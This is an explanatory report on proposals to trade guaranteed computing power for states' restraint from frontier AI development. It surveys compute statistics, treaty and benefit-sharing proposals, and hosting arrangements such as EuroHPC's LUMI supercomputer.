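# Offering states guaranteed computing power in return for forgoing frontier AI

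## What is compute, and why could it be part of a bargain?

Under some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), a state would promise not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and other states would guarantee it computing power, or "compute", in return. The guarantee could be a fixed quota, reserved capacity in a data centre that outsiders monitor or that several states run jointly, or a national reserve hosted abroad. No agreement of this kind is in force. Whether one could work depends first on what AI chips do, how many there are, where they are, and how much an outsider can learn about them.

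### Chips, training and inference

Nearly all compute for AI comes from AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. A hospital might train a model to find fractures by having chips process several hundred thousand labelled X-rays and adjust the model's internal numbers a little after each batch. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. When somebody asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, chips in a data centre do a few seconds of inference. A large training run uses many linked chips for weeks or months, whereas inference consists of many small jobs that an operator can spread over different sites.

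Engineers describe the size of a job in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: one FLOP is one piece of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which chips do that arithmetic. The two stand to each other as distance does to speed, so that

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved.

The Korean-language model A.X K1, listed in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security's index of state-backed AI projects, gives a sense of scale. Its developers trained it for about 73 days on a cluster that grew from 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, which is between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. Nvidia rates the chip at roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 8-bit number format the developers used, so the training used at most 1.3 to 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The true figure is lower because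 chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

### A stock of chips or a flow of chip-hours

The same example shows why a promise of compute can mean different things. A supplier could promise a stock, which is a number of chips that the state owns or has exclusive use of. Or it could promise a flow, which is a number of chip-hours per year on machines that somebody else owns. Commercial AI already depends heavily on flows. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

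A thousand chips running all year yield 8.76 million chip-hours, which a hundred thousand chips can deliver in under four days. An agreement that fixed only the yearly total would therefore leave open how many chips a state could use at once. That number directly affects breakout time, the time a state would need to finish a forbidden training run after deciding to break the agreement. Promising a fixed stock of chips settles the number, but without monitoring, the state could run them continuously for any purpose.

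### How much compute there is

Chips differ in speed, so computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than by the number of chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In its public database *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

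On this measure, Epoch AI put the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. In January it had announced a total of more than 15 million. The stock tripled during 2025 and has grown only a little more slowly since then. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a 2.6-fold increase over a year. At that pace the total would have passed 30 million by the autumn of 2026, though this is an extrapolation. According to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

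These estimates come from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges span about a factor of two. They rely on the makers' specifications, include chips not yet switched on, and do not subtract retired chips.

### Who has it

The newest national figures, based on customs records, come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share is still rising, and was 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

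A more familiar claim is that the United States and China have 90% between them. CNAS repeats it and traces it to Epoch's 2025 work. It matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the United States had about 75% and China 15% of the performance in a dataset of known machines. The customs figures are newer and draw on broader evidence, so 82% is the better estimate. The difference matters for a bargain because it nearly doubles everyone else's estimated share, from 10% to 18%.

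The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that 32 countries have AI data centres. The figure comes from a University of Oxford study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, *人工智能计算主权* (the title, from a Chinese repost, means "AI compute sovereignty"). But ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33 countries, of which 24 have hardware fit for training and 9 have chips suited only to inference, and Deloitte cites the Oxford work for 34. The study's scope matters more than this discrepancy. It covers nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the market and leaves out state supercomputers and companies' private data centres, so a country missing from the list may still have AI chips.

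The study shows how much the answer depends on whether one asks about territory or ownership. It counts 132 hubs, places where a cloud company rents out AI chips, and GZERO Media reports who runs them.

| What the researchers counted | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022, by country where it ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
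| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Public cloud AI hubs, by territory | 26 | 22 | 84, of which 27 in the EU | ITPro |
| Public cloud AI hubs, by nationality of operator | 87 | 39 | 6, all European | GZERO Media |

Most hubs are outside the United States and China, but companies from those two countries run nearly all of them. Supply is limited even in rich countries. In a similar survey of six cloud providers, the OECD found public cloud compute suitable for training in 13 of its member countries, compute suitable only for inference in 4 more, and none in the rest.

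China's share of the world's compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, 何 writes, because it relies on weaker chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts China's share near 5% in H100-equivalents but above 11% in gigawatts, since Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Each side in a treaty negotiation would therefore know which unit it preferred, because dividing compute by gigawatts would give different shares from dividing it by H100-equivalents.

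Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To guarantee compute to other states, the American government would have to buy capacity from these firms or require them to set it aside, because it could not supply the chips from a national store.

### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

A bargain needs something that the supplier can measure out, withhold if the other side cheats, and monitor afterwards. Of the main ingredients of AI, compute comes closest to meeting these requirements. Data and algorithms are information, and an owner who loses control of one copy cannot get it back. For example, making the AI model A.X K1 took more than a thousand chips for over two months. Anyone may now download the finished model for free, but downloading it doesn't give them any chips.

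Compute can be counted because chips are costly physical goods from very few makers. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, as 何 notes, and leave a trail in customs records. The count is least reliable where people try to evade it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. A range that wide would be a problem for a treaty inspector. But the smuggling did leave traces in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

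The same concentration lets a supplier withhold compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so a state cut off from American designs has no other source of comparable size. CNAS finds Nvidia chips in 45% of the state-backed infrastructure projects it tracks. An embargo stops new deliveries, but chips already in the country keep working for years. A supplier that rents out chip-hours from its own territory can end the service the same day.

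The biggest computing sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses that draw as much power as small cities. Without any right of inspection, its researchers use satellite images and building permits to follow 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, was able to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Small clusters are easier to hide. The 1,536 chips behind A.X K1 would fit into a corner of an ordinary commercial data centre, and the building's roof would not reveal them.

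All of this concerns the hardware, but the agreement would govern how people use it, which is much harder to monitor. People use the same chips to train frontier models, select advertisements, improve search results and run simulations in national laboratories. A satellite image can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing. Counting the chips within a country's borders also doesn't show how much compute its people use, because they can rent more from abroad. For example, current American export rules allow Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, with some restrictions.

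Two quotas of equal size in H100-equivalents could differ a good deal in what they let a state do. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times. That estimate also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

### The exchange in its simplest form

The state agrees not to develop frontier AI, or not to develop AI beyond agreed limits, and accepts some form of checking. In return, it gets a guaranteed amount of compute for its hospitals, universities, companies and public offices. They could use it to run existing models, adapt them to local languages, or train smaller ones.

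The supplier benefits because fewer frontier programmes mean fewer places where a dangerous system might emerge or a rival might overtake it. It also gains influence if it hosts the machines. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in an earlier paper by the Oxford team that states with AI compute on their territory are likely to be better placed than other states to impose their rules on AI systems. In exchange, the supplier gives up scarce chips. The supply chain is already working close to its limit, according to Europe 2031, so promising chips to one country leaves fewer for buyers elsewhere.

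How much restraint this bargain achieves depends on which state makes the promise. CNAS judges that only a handful of countries have the compute, data, talent and capital for competitive frontier models. Most states would therefore give up little today. They would be forgoing a future option, and the supplier would be providing compute as insurance against their using it. A state with a serious frontier programme would give up much more and would presumably ask for far more compute, but suppliers would also be most reluctant to send compute to such a state.

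The proposals cite a nuclear precedent. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, the American president Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and one of the AI proposals, Chips for Peace, takes its name from that phrase. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a legal bargain. States without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency; the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its parties to exchange equipment and knowledge for it. The nuclear powers also undertake to negotiate towards disarmament, but a trade of compute for restraint need not include a similar duty. The parallel is weakest in the material supplied. Ordinary reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and a state that wanted one would have to enrich the fuel further, in plants that inspectors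 know to look for. AI chips need no such conversion, because the fracture model and the forbidden model can run on the same machines. The two differ in how many chips work together, for how long, and on what.

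## Who has proposed offering compute in return for restraint?

Researchers and advocates, not governments, have made these proposals. The state's obligations range from regulating its AI companies to stopping all large training runs, and its rewards range from cash to a licence to import chips. Most of the proposals do not include the simplest exchange, in which a state gives up frontier AI and a supplier guarantees it a stated amount of compute.

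### Compute as a benefit of membership

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies found a group of states with three commitments. Each member would regulate frontier AI on its own territory to prevent catastrophes, such as someone using a model to engineer a pathogen. The members that gain most from frontier AI would share those gains, especially with members in the Global South. All members would work to keep dangerous systems away from non-members, with export controls on AI chips and cloud computing as a central tool. Most states willing to accept all three commitments could join.

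O'Keefe wants benefit-sharing to compensate member states for the burdens of following safety rules. He suggests that recipient states choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, "dedicated inference capacity", help building domestic expertise, and cash. A health ministry could use the reserved compute to read X-rays in every public hospital, but not to train a new model. O'Keefe does not specify how much compute would be reserved.

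The group can also withhold compute. A member that breaks the rules risks being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks this threat is strong because the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

He asks for a milder restraint than forgoing frontier AI. Members may still develop frontier models that meet the common safety standards, and the framework doesn't cover models without dangerous capabilities. A state with no frontier developers would therefore promise to regulate any it might have in future and to help with export controls. Asking that state to renounce frontier AI permanently would be a larger request, and might require offering more benefits.

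O'Keefe expects that the benefits will need to be generous. He writes that some people in the Global South feel the nuclear programmes of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) never lived up to their promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He wants the states that would receive the benefits to take the lead in saying what they would find attractive.

Generous benefits also carry a risk, however. If a state receives chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), then leaves the agreement and keeps both, the supplier has equipped the programme it was trying to prevent. O'Keefe concludes that benefits have to empower the states that receive them and also be robust to their defection. He calls for technical and political tools that would achieve both, but leaves their design open.

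His own list shows how demanding this requirement is:

- Access to a model on the supplier's servers ends when the supplier closes the account. Inference capacity in the supplier's data centre can end just as quickly.
- Chips on the recipient's territory go on working after an expulsion.
- Nobody can recall a copy of an adapted model once the recipient holds its weights.
- Engineers keep their training, and a government keeps the cash, although neither is enough for a frontier model while the export controls hold.

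The same inference capacity can thus pass or fail O'Keefe's test depending on where the machines stand.

He also writes that *Chips for Peace* probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. This condition matters for the states a supplier would worry about most, because a government that builds frontier AI itself, or wants a national champion to succeed, would have to police its own project.

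### Permission to import chips

Two other proposals would offer a state the right to obtain chips rather than the chips themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It rests on a sequence of steps:

1. A state passes a law on frontier AI. Companies must notify the government before a large training run, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests.
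2. An International AI Agency, which Belfield compares to the IAEA, certifies the state's rules and monitors whether it follows them.
3. Only states with certified rules may import state-of-the-art AI chips.

Belfield applies the same reasoning inside each country. A company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate the chips it needs for a frontier training run. In both cases the reward for accepting regulation is access to hardware that few firms make. He points out that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59.

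The agreement sets a condition for buying chips but does not promise an amount. A certified state would still have to pay for them and compete with other customers. Belfield expects frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, so the right to buy the chips for such a run would mean little to most governments. They would care more about chips for inference and smaller models. The agency would also promote research, access and benefit-sharing, which leaves room for aid alongside the licence.

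The licence's appeal depends on what a state can buy today. Belfield wants to build on the existing export controls. A state shut out by these controls would gain access to chips by meeting the conditions, but one that already buys chips freely would have to meet new conditions just to keep its access, and might see the agreement as more of a threat than an offer.

The licence also loses value if developers no longer need large concentrations of advanced chips. Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling if more computing power stopped producing better models, if algorithms became far more efficient, or if developers could spread a training run over many sites.

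Belfield's proposal comes closer to a bargain over frontier AI when he adds a joint project, in which the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs together in a public-private partnership with strict security. Other certified states might then import chips for ordinary uses while the partnership did the frontier training. But Belfield presents the partnership as one of four institutions that could develop over years or decades. Joining the Secure Chips Agreement would not in itself oblige a state to give up frontier training.

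The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, goes much further. It published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* online to accompany a 2025 book by two of its leading figures. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. States that join accept a ban on training AI above fixed thresholds and put all but their smallest groups of AI chips under international monitoring.

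Article I contains the rule that matters for a compute bargain, that only Parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI applies this rule to trade by presuming approval for chip sales between Parties and denial for sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking machines face stricter rules. Even when the buyer is a Party, the new international agency first assesses the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the treaty.

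A state that stayed outside the treaty would lose its access to imported chips, a much harsher consequence than missing a subsidy. Yet the articles on chips don't guarantee any Party a particular number of them, and they let the agency reduce what a Party has. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the Party must switch it off. If the agency can't monitor a chip factory, production there stops. After a violation, the treaty's Executive Council can require a state to hand over hardware. A hospital system that relied on these chips would have no guaranteed minimum, even if its government had broken no rule.

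The draft also lets members make voluntary contributions to activities that help other members, including beneficial uses of safe AI, but this provision does not allot compute to any member.

Under O'Keefe's and Belfield's proposals, the leading states could continue developing frontier AI under supervision. The MIRI draft would stop the United States and China too, if they joined. This removes a grievance, because no state would have to give up something that its supplier keeps. It also removes a reason to compensate states for their restraint, since no state would keep a frontier advantage over them. The draft justifies withholding chips from outsiders as necessary for the safety of the Parties and of life on Earth, not as a way to reward those who join.

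### Sharing benefits or sharing power

A government could also offer compute as aid, with or without a promise of restraint in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three things that states or companies could share: resources for developing AI, such as compute, data and skilled staff; access to finished systems; and money, such as part of the profits of AI companies. A pool of chips open to several countries and subsidised time on a commercial cloud would both count as development resources.

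Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for such sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign-policy interests of leading states. A bargain over restraint arises mainly from the third motive. A leading state could give others a reason to join an international agreement by making access to the benefits depend on compliance with safety protocols.

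The motive affects what kind of compute is worth offering. A donor who wants better clinics could pay for a finished application and let someone else supply the chips. A country that wants to shape its own AI needs development resources, including compute it can train on. A supplier who wants to enforce a promise will look for something it can withhold. The last two aims conflict, and Dennis and colleagues list coercion among their general objections to benefit-sharing.

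The report suggests that donors could start at once with low-risk projects such as basic digital infrastructure, while states discuss more ambitious exchanges in a dedicated forum, perhaps the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its summary describes a range of possible aid but gives no quantity of compute. That aid would become part of a bargain only if an agreement attached conditions to it.

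Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the American government could gain by offering such benefits. The United States could use them to bring other states into a coalition for safe AI development, an idea that comes from O'Keefe. It could also use them to protect its lead. If rivals agreed to stop certain high-risk development, an American project could slow down and spend more time on safety without losing that lead.

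Justen distinguishes *benefit-sharing*, which gives the recipient something valuable without significantly changing the balance of power between recipient and provider, from *power-sharing*, which does change that balance. His examples of power-sharing include handing over the weights of a frontier model, supplying offensive military technology, and granting a veto over major decisions about frontier AI. He admits that the line is blurred. Money is normally a benefit, but a very lucrative payment that the provider can't take back begins to resemble power-sharing.

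Justen warns that the United States could lose its lead if it shares scarce compute with states that want to build stronger models than its own. He considers it more realistic to share monitored compute that only runs existing models. Another possibility is chips with future hardware controls that permit some training, for instance below a set amount of compute or without certain types of data. A supplier could also limit how fast a state may run a model, or how many copies it may run in parallel, which would work like a quota without any chips changing hands. Justen does not suggest specific amounts for any of these options.

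How much an offer of compute shifts the balance of power depends on both the number of chips and the supplier's control over their use. If the United States reserved 2,000 chips in one of its own data centres for another country's hospitals and checked that they only ran finished models, the balance would hardly change. The country could start a serious training programme whenever it liked if the United States instead shipped it 100,000 chips and gave up any right to inspect them. Even the smaller reserve could produce a substantial model if the supplier allowed training on it, since the Korean model A.X K1 took at most 1,536 chips to train.

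Justen uses the distinction to argue that the offer a state will accept depends on how much it gives up. Ordinary benefits may be enough for a state that gives up little, but one that sacrifices something significant, such as its own advanced AI programme, may insist on a share of power. In his example, China stops developing extremely advanced AI in return for benefits alone. The United States could later break the agreement, keep sole control of a powerful technology, and leave China with almost nothing. If tensions were high, Justen adds, China might even attack American data centres before that could happen.

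On this argument, O'Keefe's requirement is harder to meet in the cases where restraint would matter most. A state with a serious frontier programme would want assets it could rely on if the agreement failed, and those are the assets a supplier would least want a defector to keep. The two sides' demands are much easier to reconcile when a small state only wants inference for its hospitals.

Justen describes the same difficulty from the recipient's side. A provider can cut off access to a model at any time but can't easily recover cash, so the recipient has to trust the provider more when the benefit is revocable. Chip-hours on a foreign cloud are also revocable. The supplier can withdraw them if the recipient breaks the agreement, but it could also do so after the recipient has complied.

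Justen suggests several ways to make promises more believable. The parties could begin with small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. The parties could also place something valuable with a neutral third party, and whoever broke the agreement would lose it. Justen doubts these measures would still work if one state came close to a decisive advantage over all others, because that state might then be able to break any commitment without serious consequences.

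An offer could also encourage states to speed up their AI programmes before anyone signs, because states that expect to be rewarded for slowing down have a reason to improve their bargaining position first. Rewarding only states with advanced programmes would strengthen this incentive. A supplier could weaken it by offering compute to every non-frontier state, but would then give compute to many governments that would have shown restraint anyway.

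### Offers of a place at the frontier

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan for delaying superintelligence, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, is a recommendation rather than a prediction, according to the project's announcement. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

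According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's account of an interview with Kokotajlo, the agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing.

According to *Executive summary*, an outside summary of the plan, it begins with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stopping training of new models. Verification would probably mean checking that chips are only running inference. A country such as Brazil or Indonesia could therefore keep running models on its own chips, but could not train new ones until the pause ended.

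After that, Plan A offers other states a chance to reach the frontier rather than compensation for staying away from it. One of its four principles is that several companies in several countries should reach comparable levels of capability, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. Another is that frontier training centres publish their architectures and training methods, which would help latecomers catch up. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, someone who appears to be one of the plan's writers lists having more countries with frontier AI among its advantages. The restraint is a slower pace for everyone, and none of the four principles assigns an amount of compute to a particular country.

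Plan A has a drastic answer to O'Keefe's worry about a defector who keeps the assets. If the agreement collapses, the parties lose the compute they have added since it began. A rival might hold kill switches to enforce this. The parties would also need to know where the chips are, and *Introducing Plan A* cites the project's estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The rule protects each side from the other, but a country whose public services had come to depend on the new data centres could lose access to those centres because of a dispute between the United States and China.

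*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks decision procedures and is therefore only half of a deal. If the objection is right, it matters a great deal to countries that join late, because they would need to know who decides how much compute each country may run once training resumes, and whether they have a vote.

Some proposals for middle powers, the countries with considerable resources but no leading AI company, are even further from a trade of compute for restraint. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that such countries could pool their existing and planned compute and train competitive frontier models of their own. It says they would probably have to invest significantly more to keep up with the frontier. This need not contradict CNAS's judgement that only a handful of countries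 have what competitive frontier models require, because the *Blueprint* considers countries acting together. If a joint project is feasible, a supplier would have to offer its potential members more in return for restraint.

The essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* discusses a trade in the opposite direction, in which middle powers would continue to supply the United States with advanced chips in return for continued access to frontier AI. They could put pressure on the United States by threatening to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, an idea the essay describes as far outside current political debate. Later, they might demand kill switches on American data centres.

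Few countries could make such threats. O'Keefe notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Taiwan and the Netherlands could use these chips and machines to bargain for compute or model access, because the frontier states urgently need them. Countries outside the supply chain can offer only a promise of restraint.

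### What a state could count on

An agreement could offer compute to a state in three ways. Under a *guaranteed quantity*, the supplier owes the state a stated number of chips or chip-hours, and the state can show a breach if it receives fewer. Under a *permission to buy*, the state may import or rent chips but must find the money and a seller. Under *discretionary aid*, the supplier decides how much to give and can change its mind.

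None of the offers above guarantees a set amount of compute. O'Keefe comes closest, because he would oblige the states that benefit most from frontier AI to contribute. But he sets no figure, so a supplier could provide very little and still claim to have kept its word. A compute quota would therefore have to specify an amount, a delivery date and a remedy if the supplier fails to deliver, all of which these proposals lack.

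| Proposal | Guaranteed quantity | Permission to buy | Discretionary aid | Asked of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | None; inference capacity of unstated size | Yes, for members in good standing | Partly: leading states must contribute, but the amount is open | Regulate frontier AI and help keep dangerous systems from non-members |
| Belfield | None in the import rule | Yes, for states with certified regulation | Possible through the International AI Agency | Adopt certified rules for frontier AI |
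| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | None in the articles on chips | Yes, for Parties | Voluntary contributions | Stop training above the thresholds and accept monitoring |
| Dennis and colleagues | None in the summary | Not part of the three approaches | Yes: compute, model access or money | Possibly compliance with safety protocols |
| Justen | None | Not the main subject | Yes, including monitored inference | Anything from joining a coalition to stopping high-risk development |
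| AI Futures Project | None in the four principles | Countries use their own declared compute | Not among the four principles | Declare compute, pause training, then develop AI slowly and openly |

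## Who would own, host and control the promised compute?

An agreement that fixed an amount, a delivery date and a remedy would still have to specify where the machines are located and who runs them. The same 2,000 chips could sit in a health ministry's own building, or a company abroad could own them and give the ministry remote access. With only remote access, the ministry would depend every day on a foreign company, power grid and government.

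### Four arrangements

Ownership is only one part of control. An owner may sell the chips, move them, or keep them when the agreement ends. The administrator, who holds the privileged accounts, decides whose programs run and can lock a user out. The law where the chips are located determines which courts and police can intervene. Whoever controls physical access and the power supply can stop the machines, even without legal authority.

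The simplest arrangement is for the supplier to deliver the chips. The state or one of its companies then owns them, and local engineers run them under local law. The supplier may attach conditions to the sale, such as a ban on reselling, but has to enforce them from abroad. Unless the chips contain a kill switch like those in Plan A, the supplier's only leverage after delivery is to withhold spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips.

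A monitored data centre on the state's territory divides control between the two sides. Typically, a foreign cloud company would own the chips, hold the administrator accounts, reserve part of the capacity for the state and admit inspectors. The company could lock the state out within minutes. If the state then sent police to seize the hardware, its engineers would have to run the machines without the company's passwords or support.

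In a jointly run facility, several states pay for one large machine and each receives a share of its computing time. A common body owns the machine and one member hosts it. The other members have votes and legal rights but no physical control over it.

A hosted reserve serves one state but is located in another country. The state it serves may own the chips, lease them, or hold a claim to a number of chip-hours. The reserve has only the protections the host country has granted by treaty or contract.

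| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Whose law applies | Who administers the system | Who can physically stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to the state | The state or a local company | The state's own, plus any export conditions | The state's chosen operator | The state |
| Reserved capacity in a monitored data centre on its soil | Usually the foreign cloud company | The state's own, plus the contract and the international agreement | The cloud company, under inspection | The state, through the building and the grid; the company, through its staff and accounts |
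| Share of a jointly run facility | The common body, sometimes with the host | The members' common rules, then the host's law | An operator in the host country | The host country and the operator |
| Hosted reserve | The host's company or the state | The host's, except where a treaty grants immunity or applies the state's law | The host's operator or the state's own staff | The host country and the operator |

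Whichever government hosts the machines can always shut them down, so the supplier and the recipient will each prefer to host them. A monitored data centre in the recipient state gives each side some power to interrupt the other. A joint facility replaces the dispute between the two governments with common rules, provided the host follows them.

### Raw machines and managed services

The location of the chips alone doesn't determine what a state may do with them. Dennis and colleagues point out that donors can subsidise two types of cloud service. Infrastructure as a service gives users direct, virtual access to hardware, which suits skilled teams who want to design new kinds of model. Platform as a service adds ready-made tools and software, so that users can build an application without managing the underlying machines.

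A customer with raw machines installs its own software and can train any model that the chips and available hours allow, whether a hospital's model for detecting fractures or a defence laboratory's language model. The provider would know how many chips the customer had used and for how long, but would need technical monitoring to learn more.

On a managed platform, the provider chooses the tools. A hospital, for example, might upload labelled X-rays, pick an existing image model from a menu and start a job that adapts it. The provider can leave large language models off the menu or limit the length of a job. But many commercial platforms also accept a customer's own training code, so an agreement that permitted "managed access" without listing the permitted jobs could allow almost as much as renting raw machines.

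A still narrower service offers only a finished model. Some providers adapt the model to a customer's data but keep the weights, so the customer can't take the adapted model elsewhere.

Raw access is the more generous offer for a country with experienced engineers, but other countries could find it hard to use. For example, LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has AMD chips. Sigma2's *LUMI*, a user guide from Norway's national supercomputing provider, warns that these chips do not support CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia chips. Researchers whose programs depend on CUDA may have to convert them, while those who use a common AI library, such as PyTorch, can start right away. A health ministry with three programmers might get more from a managed service with half the computing power.

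The managed service would give that ministry less independence, however. The provider would handle patients' data and could remove a tool or model that the hospitals have come to rely on. Dennis and colleagues see an advantage of cloud compute in the donor's ability to grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. Because of that flexibility, a state that has given up its own programme has reason to ask for notice periods, a right to export its adapted models, and a fixed list of services that the provider must maintain.

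### EuroHPC as a working joint facility

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a public body in Luxembourg through which the European Union and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. Countries can take part without renouncing frontier AI, but EuroHPC has had to work out how to divide one machine among many governments, and it has done so in law.

The rule stands in Article 17 of EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. For each of the largest machines, the Union's share of the running time is directly proportional to what it pays towards the total cost of buying and operating it:

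Union's share of access time = Union's contribution ÷ total cost of ownership, up to 50%.

If a machine cost €200 million over its life and the Union paid €80 million, the Union would control 40% of its computing time. The other 60% would go to the country hosting the machine, or to all the countries in a hosting consortium, which the regulation lets divide that time among themselves. For mid-range machines, the Union's share can't exceed 35%.

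The regulation also settles the four questions about control. EuroHPC owns the largest machines and co-owns the mid-range ones with public bodies from the host countries. It must have a hosting entity, such as a national computing centre, run each machine. EU law governs the contract between them, the host country's law applies to matters EU law doesn't cover, and the Court of Justice of the European Union decides disputes. Every January the hosting entity must submit an audit report on who used the machine in the previous year.

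LUMI predates these rules, since EuroHPC ordered it in 2020, but it follows the same pattern. EuroHPC owns the machine and a consortium of countries runs it, according to EuroHPC JU (2022). The consortium had ten members then, and LUMI's website now lists eleven. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, half the resources belong to EuroHPC and half to the consortium, and each country's share of the consortium's half depends on how much it paid.

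For example, Sigma2 estimated Norway's share of LUMI at 2% while the machine was still under construction. Sigma2's guide describes the partners' shares as equal, but that can't be right, because half the machine split equally among ten partners would give each 5%, and according to LUMI the shares depend on contributions. The main section of LUMI has 2,560 nodes with four AI chips each, or 10,240 chips. Running without interruption, they would deliver about 90 million chip-hours a year.

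| Part of LUMI | Share of the machine | Chip-hours a year at most | Who chooses the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | 50% | 44.9 million | Expert reviewers, in an open competition |
| Norway | about 2% | 1.8 million | Norway, by its own rules |
| The other ten countries together | about 48% | 43.1 million | Each country, by its own rules |

Norway's 1.8 million chip-hours equal 205 chips running all year, or the whole machine running for about a week. LUMI has no hardware set aside for any partner. A Norwegian job joins the same queue as a Polish or Finnish one and may run on any part of the system, and the chip-hours it uses are deducted from Norway's balance. Norway therefore has a flow of chip-hours but no stock of chips. It gets about as many chip-hours a year as the Korean model A.X K1 needed, but LUMI's chips are older and much slower than the ones used for that model.

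This can be a good bargain for a country that only wants to use AI. Belgium is LUMI's largest partner after Finland, and its Dutch-speaking region, Flanders, contributed €3.5 million. In a press release, *One of the world's most powerful supercomputers, LUMI* (2020), the Flemish supercomputing centre (VSC) expected that sum to at least double the computing capacity available to Flanders for five years, at a much lower cost than owning the equipment. A national machine has to be large enough for its busiest week and is partly idle at other times, whereas users in eleven countries seldom all need LUMI at once.

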